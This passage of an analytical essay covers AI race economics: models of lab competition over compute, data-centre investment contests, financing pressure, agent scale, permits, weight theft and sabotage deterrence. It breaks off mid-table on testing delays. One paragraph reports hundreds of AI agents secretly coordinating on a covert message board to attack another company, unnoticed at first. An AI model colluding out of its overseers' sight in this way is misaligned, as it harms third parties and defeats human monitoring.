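| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a reduction of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing it after the externality lowers the probability from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

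The order matters because each cause multiplies the other's effect. A lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept a given sacrifice, such as a worse chance at the prize, only if it gains three times as much safety. If it counted all the danger, it would risk much less for the same prize. Quoting the 91% as the share of the danger that competition causes would therefore be misleading. With only one of the two causes, the labs would put at most 3.1% of their computing power into capability research.

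The common rule in the table is close to a complete halt, since labs would put only 0.06% of their computing power into capability research. A rule that could delay the end of the period by no more than a year would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less. The best such rule sets research at 7.7% of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe is then 47%.

More labs make the race worse in this model, raising the probability from 53% with two labs to 81% with four. Each new lab brings its own computing power, so the result doesn't depend on splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms, as it did in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

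Requiring more safety work would help much less without a limit on speed. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, using all the computing power they had left. The probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

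### One careful lab, or no secrets

If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. One lab achieves a similar share of the reduction when the limit is milder. If it alone cuts to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, while a rule holding all three labs at 10% would lower it to 52%.

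Most of the benefit comes from the careful lab's own caution rather than its influence on rivals. If the rivals had not reacted at all, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources of danger would have almost disappeared. However, the careful lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one third to about 1%.

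Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly would not hold, since each lab would gain by breaking it. This seems too pessimistic for real companies. The labs in his model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot make their restraint conditional on anyone else's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs can do this, and that is what makes pacing possible. Which model is nearer the truth depends on whether labs can detect a broken promise early enough for their response to hurt the lab that broke it.

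One way to slow Gan's labs without limiting their speed would be for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately, so that all of them worked from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would end. The externality would also disappear, because each lab's research would advance all three labs equally, and its share of the benefit from faster progress would match its share of the danger. The labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

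Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, it can hold some research back, and foreign rivals can read whatever it releases. The model also covers only the danger of AI systems escaping their developers' control. It leaves out the harm people might do with published methods, which could be a strong reason not to publish them. Showing an auditor how much computing power goes to safety is a different policy and would not remove a lab's incentive to get ahead.

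### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says his inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Four of them come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy post published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026: the 18-month period, the three companies, the 75% probability of catastrophe, and the 40% probability under outside risk assessment. The post gives these figures "for the sake of example" and describes both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe as highly uncertain.

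Gan also uses the 40% figure differently from the post it comes from. In the post, it is the risk that might remain if the government capped each company's risk while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan treats it as the risk that remains after a 12-month pause at the start of the period, and uses it to set how much safety research achieves in a month. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down.

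The strength of the contest is not a measurement either. Gan assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, then chooses the contest strength that makes this their best choice. No contest strength does so in any of these cases:

- The period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%.
- The probability after the 12-month pause is above about 49%, instead of 40%.
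- More than about 79% of the hazard at full speed comes from having powerful systems in use, as opposed to training more powerful ones.

The labs can still race when the model fails to fit the 50%. When the period is short, moving faster also reduces the time spent in danger. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength and shortens the period to 9 or 12 months, the labs put 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows.

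The contest explains less of the reduction when the assumed danger is lower. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69% of the reduction if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality now explains the larger part.

If labs put the danger of a full-speed race below about 12%, they would exceed the assumed speed of 50% even with no prize to win, because being paid sooner would outweigh the share of the danger that each lab counts. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%, though he argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates. A lab that accepted the survey figures would hurry even without a contest. Because Gan infers the strength of the contest from the speed, a lab that hurried because it was optimistic about the danger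 would appear in his model as one that badly wanted to win.

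## Data centres as an investment contest

The labs in Gan's model divide up computing power they already have. Real labs and their suppliers are also competing to build more. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US economic growth in the year to the last quarter of 2025.

### The size of the build-out

Five American companies do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure at about $150 billion in 2023. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The table combines Wachter and Wachter's figures with 2026 guidance from *Follow the CAPEX*, which Fitzgerald (2026) compiled from October's earnings announcements. Oracle's 2026 figure is an earlier forecast.

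| Capex, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates from June, when no company had given formal guidance for that year. In October Amazon said it expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected a significant increase. The table exaggerates Microsoft's growth between 2025 and 2026, because the 2025 figure covers the financial year that ended in June 2025 and the 2026 figure covers the calendar year. Some of the money also has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, also builds warehouses, and its cloud business accounted for about 65% of its capex in the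 third quarter of 2026.

Even so, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in that quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the five companies' capex will equal about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment at its peak in the late 1990s. The 2.4% figure is somewhat too high as a measure of investment within the US, because it includes what the companies spend abroad.

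The table also leaves out some large builders. SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 sum going to the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta owns only 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the buildings when they are ready.

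Companies often describe AI capacity by the electricity it needs. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on Anthropic's commitment to use 5 gigawatts of capacity with Amazon's Trainium chips and OpenAI's commitment to use 2 gigawatts.

Until recently the big companies could pay for their data centres from profits. Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 70% in a year for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined, to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms borrowed $243 billion through bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023.

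### The simplest contest

Economists have a standard model of this kind of spending. In a contest, every entrant pays its costs and the prize goes to one or a few. Suppose that n firms compete for a single prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The firm therefore keeps spending until V × Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1, when the last dollar only just pays for itself. If all the firms are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and each firm spends

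x = (n − 1)V/n².

When three firms compete for a prize of 900, each spends 200, for a total of 600. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, worth 300 on average, so it expects a profit of 100. If all three spent only 100, their chances would be the same and each would expect a profit of 200. But if two firms spent 100, the third would do best by spending about 224, for an expected profit of about 251. An agreement to spend less would therefore benefit all three firms, but each would be tempted to break it.

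Two firms together spend half the value of the prize, three spend two-thirds and five spend 80%. As the number of firms grows, total spending rises but each firm spends less, for the same reason that players in Polborn's model became less reckless when more of them competed.

A firm in this contest should sometimes spend less when its rivals spend more. If two of the three firms raised their spending from 200 to 300, the third would do best to cut its own from 200 to about 135, because each dollar would now buy a smaller share of the total. If its rivals had already spent more than the whole prize, it should spend nothing. These results are a reason to doubt the claim in *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) that heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm, meaning the best choice whatever its rivals do.

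### What the BIS model adds

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, presents a more realistic model of the contest. Firms in the model compete over time for a few dominant positions, and they can borrow money and invest in one another.

Firms spend less on a contest when it has several winners. The paper cites work by Clark and Riis on contests of this kind. Under their method, if the prize of 900 is split into two prizes of 450 and no firm can win both, each of the three firms spends 125 instead of 200. With three prizes of 300, each firm would be sure of a prize and would have no reason to spend anything. The argument that firms are building wastefully therefore depends on their believing that the AI market has room for only a few of them. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* says only that this belief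 may be part of what drives the investment.

A firm that orders chips and signs leases before its rivals may gain a head start, but it must commit before it knows how much customers will pay. In the BIS model, the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely. Shortages of chips and electricity can add to the risk, because firms sign long contracts to secure supply and must pay even if demand is lower than expected.

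Debt makes a bust more damaging. A firm that can't repay its loans may have to sell its equipment quickly, in what economists call a fire sale. AI chips are specialised, so the natural buyers are other AI companies, which are likely to be short of money at the same time. The price falls, which reduces the value of other borrowers' equipment. In the model, losses therefore grow with debt, and larger booms lead to deeper busts.

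Circular financing can also spread trouble between firms. A chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab promises to buy chips or computing power from it for several years. The investor's money then comes back to it as revenue. If the lab fails, the investor loses both its stake and a customer. According to the working paper, one firm's failure can spread to others through these links, especially where a few firms are at the centre of many deals.

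The paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times that level where customers buy little more when prices fall. If those ratios applied to a single year's spending of $800 billion, the excess would be about $270 billion in the first case and $530 billion in the second.

The model's values come from company accounts and disclosed AI deals, and the annual report's version also draws on past technology booms. These sources can show how much firms have invested and who has financed whom, but they can't show how many firms will end up dominant, how much a data centre built today improves a firm's chance of being one of them, or how customers will respond to much cheaper AI. The difference between 1.5 and three shows how much the customer response matters.

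The BIS model assumes that firms are in a contest and estimates how much they over-invest as a result, so its estimate can't be evidence that a contest drives their investment.

### Too much compared with what?

In the simple contest, spending only changes which firm wins, so the firms would be better off if they all spent very little. Real data centres also do useful work, so it is harder to say how much spending on them is excessive.

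Suppose that three firms build computing capacity at a cost of 1 per unit, and that their total revenue is 60 times the square root of their total capacity. (The numbers are invented, and this is not the BIS model.) Revenue rises with capacity, but ever more slowly, because the firms have to cut prices to sell more:

| Total capacity | Revenue | Price per unit | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
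| 900 | 1,800 | 2.0 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 500 |
| 3,600 | 3,600 | 1.0 | 0 |

The firms' combined profit is highest at 900 units, which is what a monopolist would build. Three rivals would build 2,500, or 2.8 times as much, because each gains revenue by adding capacity but ignores the revenue its rivals lose when the price falls. If demand were more elastic, so that revenue grew in proportion to capacity to the power of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the rivals would build only 2.2 times as much as a monopolist. This fits the direction of the BIS result.

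Although the three rivals have built far more capacity than is good for them, customers gain from the lower price. At 2,500 units, customers are still willing to pay 1.2 for a unit that costs 1 to build, so society as a whole would benefit from more capacity, up to 3,600 units.

An estimate of over-investment depends on whose gains it counts. *The AI investment race* compares investment with AI's social returns. The annual report's version of the model, by the economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, defines the surplus as revenue minus capital spending and debt service, which leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. This surplus shrinks as the companies commit more capital, and it can turn negative if AI proves only half as productive as hoped and part of the financing unravels.

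Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that private firms would normally build too little AI because so much of the benefit goes to others, and that the American stock-market boom is usefully correcting this shortage. That is possible, but firms could still build too much, because customers also gain less if AI disappoints.

### What executives say about building too little

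Several executives have said that they would rather build too much than too little. On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than that of over-investing, partly because Google could find other uses for spare equipment and partly because failing to be at the front would harm the company. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in building too slowly, which could leave a company badly placed if superintelligence arrived early.

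This reasoning can justify a data centre that will probably stand idle. Suppose that lacking a data centre when customers want it costs a firm four times as much as owning one that nobody needs. The firm should then build whenever the chance that customers will want it is above 20%.

A monopolist would make the same kind of calculation, so the reasoning alone doesn't prove rivalry. But a shortage is more harmful to a company with rivals than to a monopolist. A customer whom Google turns away can go to Microsoft instead of waiting for new capacity, and may never come back. Pichai's remark about being at the front and Zuckerberg's about being badly placed suggest that both had this kind of loss in mind.

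Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, gave a different defence in October 2026. He told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years might be more convenient, but that this was "not the world that we live in". He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon could pay for its plan. His remarks don't make clear whether customers or competitors were setting the timetable. Executives also make such remarks to shareholders worried about the cost, so they have a reason to present the spending as unavoidable.

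### Perhaps the customers are there

Wachter and Wachter explain the same spending without assuming a contest between developers. They treat the AI sector as a single investor that maximises its value. This investor adds capital until the expected return on the last dollar just covers the cost of financing it and the wear on the equipment. When AI suddenly becomes more productive, the sector has far too little capital and invests heavily to catch up.

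They then infer productivity growth from the spending. The investment they project for 2027 would be justified only if AI-sector productivity had risen by a factor of about 2.7. Further jumps may follow, and across their scenarios AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. They argue that the spending is a sign of what the companies expect, because the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match it.

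This investment is good evidence that the companies expect large profits, but weaker evidence about the source of those profits. A firm may invest because AI will create new value or because the investment will help it take business from a rival. Either reason can make the investment worthwhile, but only the first implies that AI has become more productive. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the sector's desired capital rises in proportion to productivity. If rivalry had made that capital 1.5 times as large, the same reasoning would imply that productivity rises by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 2.7.

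Their method also assumes that the companies' expectations are reasonable. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that expectations for AI may be too high, which could cause over-investment even in an industry with one firm.

The companies say they can't keep up with customer demand. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft had just cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which fits her account. Compared with a year earlier, cloud revenue was up 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon, and had more than doubled at Google.

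These figures make it hard to argue that the companies are building only to outdo one another. But the demand isn't independent of the race. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the largest customers, and their commitments support Wachter and Wachter's forecast for Amazon. If the labs want so much computing power because they fear falling behind each other, their rivalry drives construction even when a cloud company is simply serving its customers. Circular financing makes the demand harder to interpret, because a cloud company may have supplied some of the money the lab is spending.

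A shortage exists only at a particular price. A firm with more customers than it can serve could raise its prices until demand matched its capacity. If it keeps prices low to stop customers from leaving for a competitor, rivalry is causing part of the shortage.

Meta fits the demand explanation least well because, unlike the other four companies in the table, it has not built its business on renting computing power to others. It told investors in October that its Muse model was very expensive to run, and that it expected Muse to become profitable after a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency and growth in revenue. Its data-centre spending is a bet on future products, which could equally reflect fear of rivals or optimism.

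### How to tell rivalry from demand

All the big companies are raising their spending together, as they would if demand for AI were growing or if each were reacting to the others. In the simple contest, a firm would cut back if two rivals suddenly spent more, unless the prize had also grown. Shared expectations about the size of the prize therefore explain the pattern at least as well as a chain of reactions does.

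A more informative test would be how a company responds when a rival is delayed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a late power connection or a court order. If the company then relaxed its own plans, it had probably been building partly to stay ahead. The test would work best for data centres that a lab uses for its own research, since a cloud company might expand during a rival's delay just to serve customers it has gained from that rival.

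In October, Microsoft reported that late deliveries had reduced its planned spending, while Amazon and Alphabet left their forecasts unchanged and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. That increase is too small, and a few weeks too short a time, to show much about how the companies respond to one another.

Companies' internal investment papers would be better evidence. In a proposal for a data centre, a company might forecast revenue with and without a rival's expansion, or state that the project will lose money but has to go ahead for strategic reasons. Regulators and courts can sometimes obtain such papers.

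In the longer run, prices and use will help show whether demand or rivalry drove the construction. If the new data centres fill up at prices that cover their full cost, demand is enough to explain most of them. If many stand empty, the companies built too much, but the cause could be either rivalry or a mistaken forecast that they all shared. Share prices are also ambiguous evidence. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, but investors were worried about slower growth in its search business as well as about capital spending.

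The BIS assumes a contest in its model and finds too much investment. Wachter and Wachter assume that the sector invests the right amount given its expectations, and find a boom in productivity. Both explanations can fit the same capex figures, and neither the BIS nor Wachter and Wachter test one against the other. The best direct evidence of rivalry is still what Pichai and Zuckerberg have said, which does not show how much less their companies would build without competitors.

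### Waste is not the same as danger

Economists call it over-investment when the last data centres built cost more than they are worth. Shareholders and lenders bear most of the loss, though a crash could hurt the wider economy. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that a bubble in a new technology can leave real benefits if investors paid for it with shares instead of debt, and that policymakers should mainly worry when banks are lending the money. Debt may also affect when firms release their products, which is a separate issue from over-investment.

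The danger to the public depends on what companies do with the computing power. An empty data centre wastes money without making any AI system more capable. A data centre in use may be running office software, testing a model for safety or training a more dangerous model, and capital spending figures don't distinguish between these uses.

Investment can also be dangerous without being wasteful. In the example with three firms, society's best level of capacity was 3,600 units, assuming no harm to people who neither build nor buy it. Suppose now that each unit does those people harm worth 1. The best level falls to 900, because a unit is worth building only if customers value it at 2 or more, enough to cover both its cost and the harm. The three firms still build 2,500 units, because the harm doesn't change their costs, sales or profits. That total was below the best level before, but is now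 almost three times as high as the best level.

This change would not appear in any estimate based on company accounts. If Wachter and Wachter's most optimistic scenario came true, today's spending might look modest, and investors would have no reason to complain. But AI would also be advancing very quickly, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous.

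## How the build-out adds to haste and danger

Once a lab has agreed to rent a data centre, it has to earn enough to pay the rent. When the chips arrive, it can run more agents and do research faster. Builders often want electricity sooner than the grid can supply it, and they may finish a site before it is secure. Each of these could make a race more dangerous, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

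### Bills that arrive whether or not a model is ready

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic don't own large data centres and buy their computing power from cloud companies. Much of the borrowing for AI therefore appears in other companies' accounts. According to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI had no debt of its own in June 2026 and spent only $46 million a quarter on long-lived assets. But a contract that a lab can't cancel works much like a debt.

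Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of this or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Later tallies of up to $807 billion include conditional deals. OpenAI has committed to spending around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

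The table adds third-quarter results from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). An asterisk marks figures that come from unnamed sources or press accounts of unpublished documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion* | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion* | $567 million |
| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by 2030* | At least $518 billion over a decade* |
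| Money available | Over $130 billion on its balance sheet in September | $81.3 billion raised in November |

Paid evenly over four years, OpenAI's commitments would cost nearly $190 billion a year. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the company's annualised revenue in November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as in September and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, has publicly given a similar figure for September. Unnamed sources cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) say the company will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

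Anthropic is much closer to covering its current costs. But its five largest computing deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about one and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Such bills can encourage early releases because a firm has to pay them whatever it does, which makes delay more expensive. Suppose that a new agent would bring in $1 billion a month in revenue for a lab and use $600 million a month of rented computing power. If the lab could cancel the rental, an extra month of testing would cost it $400 million in lost profit. If it had to pay the rent anyway, the month would cost the full $1 billion. A lab that thought the testing was worth $700 million would do it in the first case and skip it in the second.

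The lab can reduce this loss by finding another use for the chips. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has, so it could keep selling an older model while it tested the new one. A lab with idle chips would lose more by waiting.

Debt can also make a risky release more attractive to shareholders. Suppose a firm owes 100. If it releases an agent now, it has an even chance of earning 220 or of causing an accident that leaves it with nothing. If it tests first, it earns 130 for certain. Without the debt, testing is better, since releasing now earns only 110 on average. With the debt, the shareholders keep 30 if the firm tests and an average of 60 if it releases now, because the lenders take the loss after an accident. OpenAI doesn't seem close enough to bankruptcy for this to matter much yet. Its $130 billion would cover almost three years of cash burn at the reported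 rate, if all of it is available to spend.

A share listing can ease a developer's need for cash, but it can also increase the pressure to grow. Anthropic's listing in November raised a record sum, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI hopes to list in 2027, and the Journal reports that its investors have become more worried about its finances. OpenAI plans to show more advertising in ChatGPT, which would bring in money without requiring a more capable agent. But it also plans to launch models for markets such as cybersecurity.

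Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). This is some evidence that a coming listing doesn't always lead to haste. The figures show that both labs need much more revenue, but they don't show that either lab timed a particular release to meet a bill.

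A lab without competitors could sign the same contracts and face the same pressure, but it could probably spend another month on testing without losing its customers. OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding and office tools, so it has more to lose from a delay.

### More chips, more agents at once

Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. An agent uses computing power while it works, so a lab with more chips can run more agents at once.

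If the agents behave no better than before, running more of them means more accidents. If a lab ran 30,000 agents that each did 20 tasks a day, and one task in a million went seriously wrong, it would have about four serious failures a week. With twice as many agents it would have about eight, unless it also halved the failure rate. If one person could follow 20 agents, supervising all 30,000 would take 1,500 people on every shift, so in practice other software has to do most of the watching.

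This calculation treats each failure as a separate event, which may be too optimistic. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and nobody noticed at first. The agents had shared information on a covert message board, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Agents that can find and help one another may do things that none of them could do alone.

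Extra chips also speed up research on the next model. Tom's Hardware calculates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use of Claude, rather than on serving customers. Twice as many chips may not double the pace of research, because some experiments depend on the results of others and people still have to decide what is worth trying.

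Safety researchers can use the same chips to test models, study how they work and run software that monitors agents. If a lab always gave 5% of its computing power to safety, as in Gan's baseline, doubling its chips would also double the computing power for safety. Whether this made the lab safer would depend on how much the extra computing power improved safety and capability, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. At Anthropic, training, research and customers all draw on one pool of computing power, and the company hasn't revealed how it divides that pool, according to Tom's Hardware. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that a bigger build-out allows more agents, but not that it makes the lab as a whole more dangerous.

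### Power first, permits later

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate its own electricity. xAI, now part of SpaceX, did this for its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. At the first site it ran up to 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

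The turbines for Colossus 2 stand just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that they would not need air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026, counting at least 27 turbines in its complaint. Together these could generate 495 megawatts and emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. There were 69 turbines by October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

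On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She found that the regulator had fairly told xAI its position, but that this position did not bind the court and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. The NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction was still open (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*).

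xAI chose equipment that the regulator was willing to exempt, and the neighbours have had to live with the exhaust while a court decides whether the exemption was valid.

The possible fines may be a weak deterrent, because even the maximum could cost xAI less than leaving its chips idle. The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. xAI has announced a $20 billion investment in the Southaven operation, and the wait for some large gas turbines is more than five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited by The Vanguard USA.

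It is hard to say how much of this haste came from rivalry, since a company with waiting customers would also want power quickly. But the US government has defended the speed on strategic grounds. When the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, it argued that such cases can threaten technological growth and national security. Judge Brown rejected that attempt on 19 October.

In Texas, fast construction led to a pause. By August 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was considering requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record peak demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centres, according to News Anyway's *Texas Data Center Backlash Is Deserved, Governor Abbott Says* (2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect and stopped new grid connections until it was complete. On 21 September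 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. He blamed the backlash against data centres on the speed of construction and on developers' failure to win local support.

Much of that queue will never become data centres. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". When connections are scarce, developers have a reason to apply early and in several places, which lengthens the queue for everyone. Texas now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests within the state.

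The pause on permits was short and incomplete. In October campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency said it suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, about eight weeks after Abbott's order. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre.

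The audit took longer, and on 3 December ERCOT was still finishing it and planned to present the findings on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Respondents for only six of more than 400 projects had said they were open to publishing their answers. By then, Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium when she takes office in January.

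These cases of haste are well documented, but the harms are polluted air, a strained grid and heavy water use, which don't make an AI model more dangerous. The haste affects AI safety indirectly, because a developer that gets power sooner can train its models and run its agents sooner.

### Theft and sabotage

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights. A thief might break into the network, enter the building, tamper with equipment before delivery or recruit an employee. The researchers described five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They thought labs would probably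 need help from national-security agencies to reach the highest level.

Some of these protections are hard to add later. A builder should check its suppliers before it installs their equipment, vet contractors before they come on site and plan isolated networks before it connects the machines. This takes time, and every week of delay leaves expensive chips unused.

Renting computing capacity makes model weights harder to protect, because a lab has to rely on the provider's security as well as its own. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it has several kinds of equipment to protect. RAND advised labs to keep their weights on a small number of closely controlled systems, but a lab that is adding capacity wherever it can find it will be tempted to spread them more widely.

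The link between haste and poor security is still an inference. RAND's researchers studied what good security requires, but not whether data centres built quickly are easier to steal from. A new site could be better protected than an old one if its builder planned for security from the start.

Theft of model weights would also make the race closer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. A rival that stole the leader's weights could wipe out most of that lead at once.

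A rival that can't catch up might try to stop the leader instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a state would consider sabotage if it thought another was about to gain overwhelming power through AI or lose control of it. It could disrupt a training run with a cyberattack, cut off a data centre's power or, in the extreme case, bomb the site. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and argue that the threat could deter states from seeking dominance.

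Suppose a state rates its loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and its loss from carrying out sabotage, including retaliation, at 20. If sabotage were certain to work, the state would attack once it thought the rival had more than a 20% chance of becoming dominant. Large data centres make the threat of sabotage more believable, because they are hard to hide and depend on power and cooling that an attacker can reach.

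The main objection is that neither side can tell when a project has crossed the threshold. Satellite pictures can show a data centre's size, but not whether its chips are running office software or training a dangerous model. Progress may also come from better algorithms, or from a model that a lab uses only internally. A state could therefore attack a harmless site, or act only after the developer had copied the weights elsewhere. Fear of an attack would also give developers a reason to hide their work and finish it quickly.

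Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose setting clearer rules on escalation, building data centres far from cities and introducing some form of inspection. Inspection would answer part of the objection. But if two governments trusted each other enough to allow it, they might be able to agree on limits without threatening each other's data centres.

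## How competition brings agents into use early

A developer with a working agent can keep testing it and find more faults, but it pays rent while it waits. If a rival releases first, the developer may also lose customers, the data those customers would have produced by using the agent, and researchers who would rather work for the leader.

### One more week of testing

Suppose that an untested agent has a 10% chance of causing a serious incident, and that each week of testing removes a fifth of the remaining risk. An incident would cost the developer $1 billion and other people $4 billion. Without a rival, each week of delay costs the developer $5 million. With a rival about to launch a similar agent, it costs $15 million, because the developer also loses $6 million in customers, $3 million in useful data and $1 million in staff. (All these numbers are invented.)

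The first week of testing lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, which saves the developer $20 million on average. The second week saves $16 million and the third $12.8 million. A developer with a rival stops after two weeks, because a third week would cost more than it saves. Without a rival, it would test for seven weeks.

| Does it have a rival? | Whose losses does it count? | Weeks of testing | Remaining risk |
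|---|---|---|---|
| No | Its own | 7 | 2.1% |
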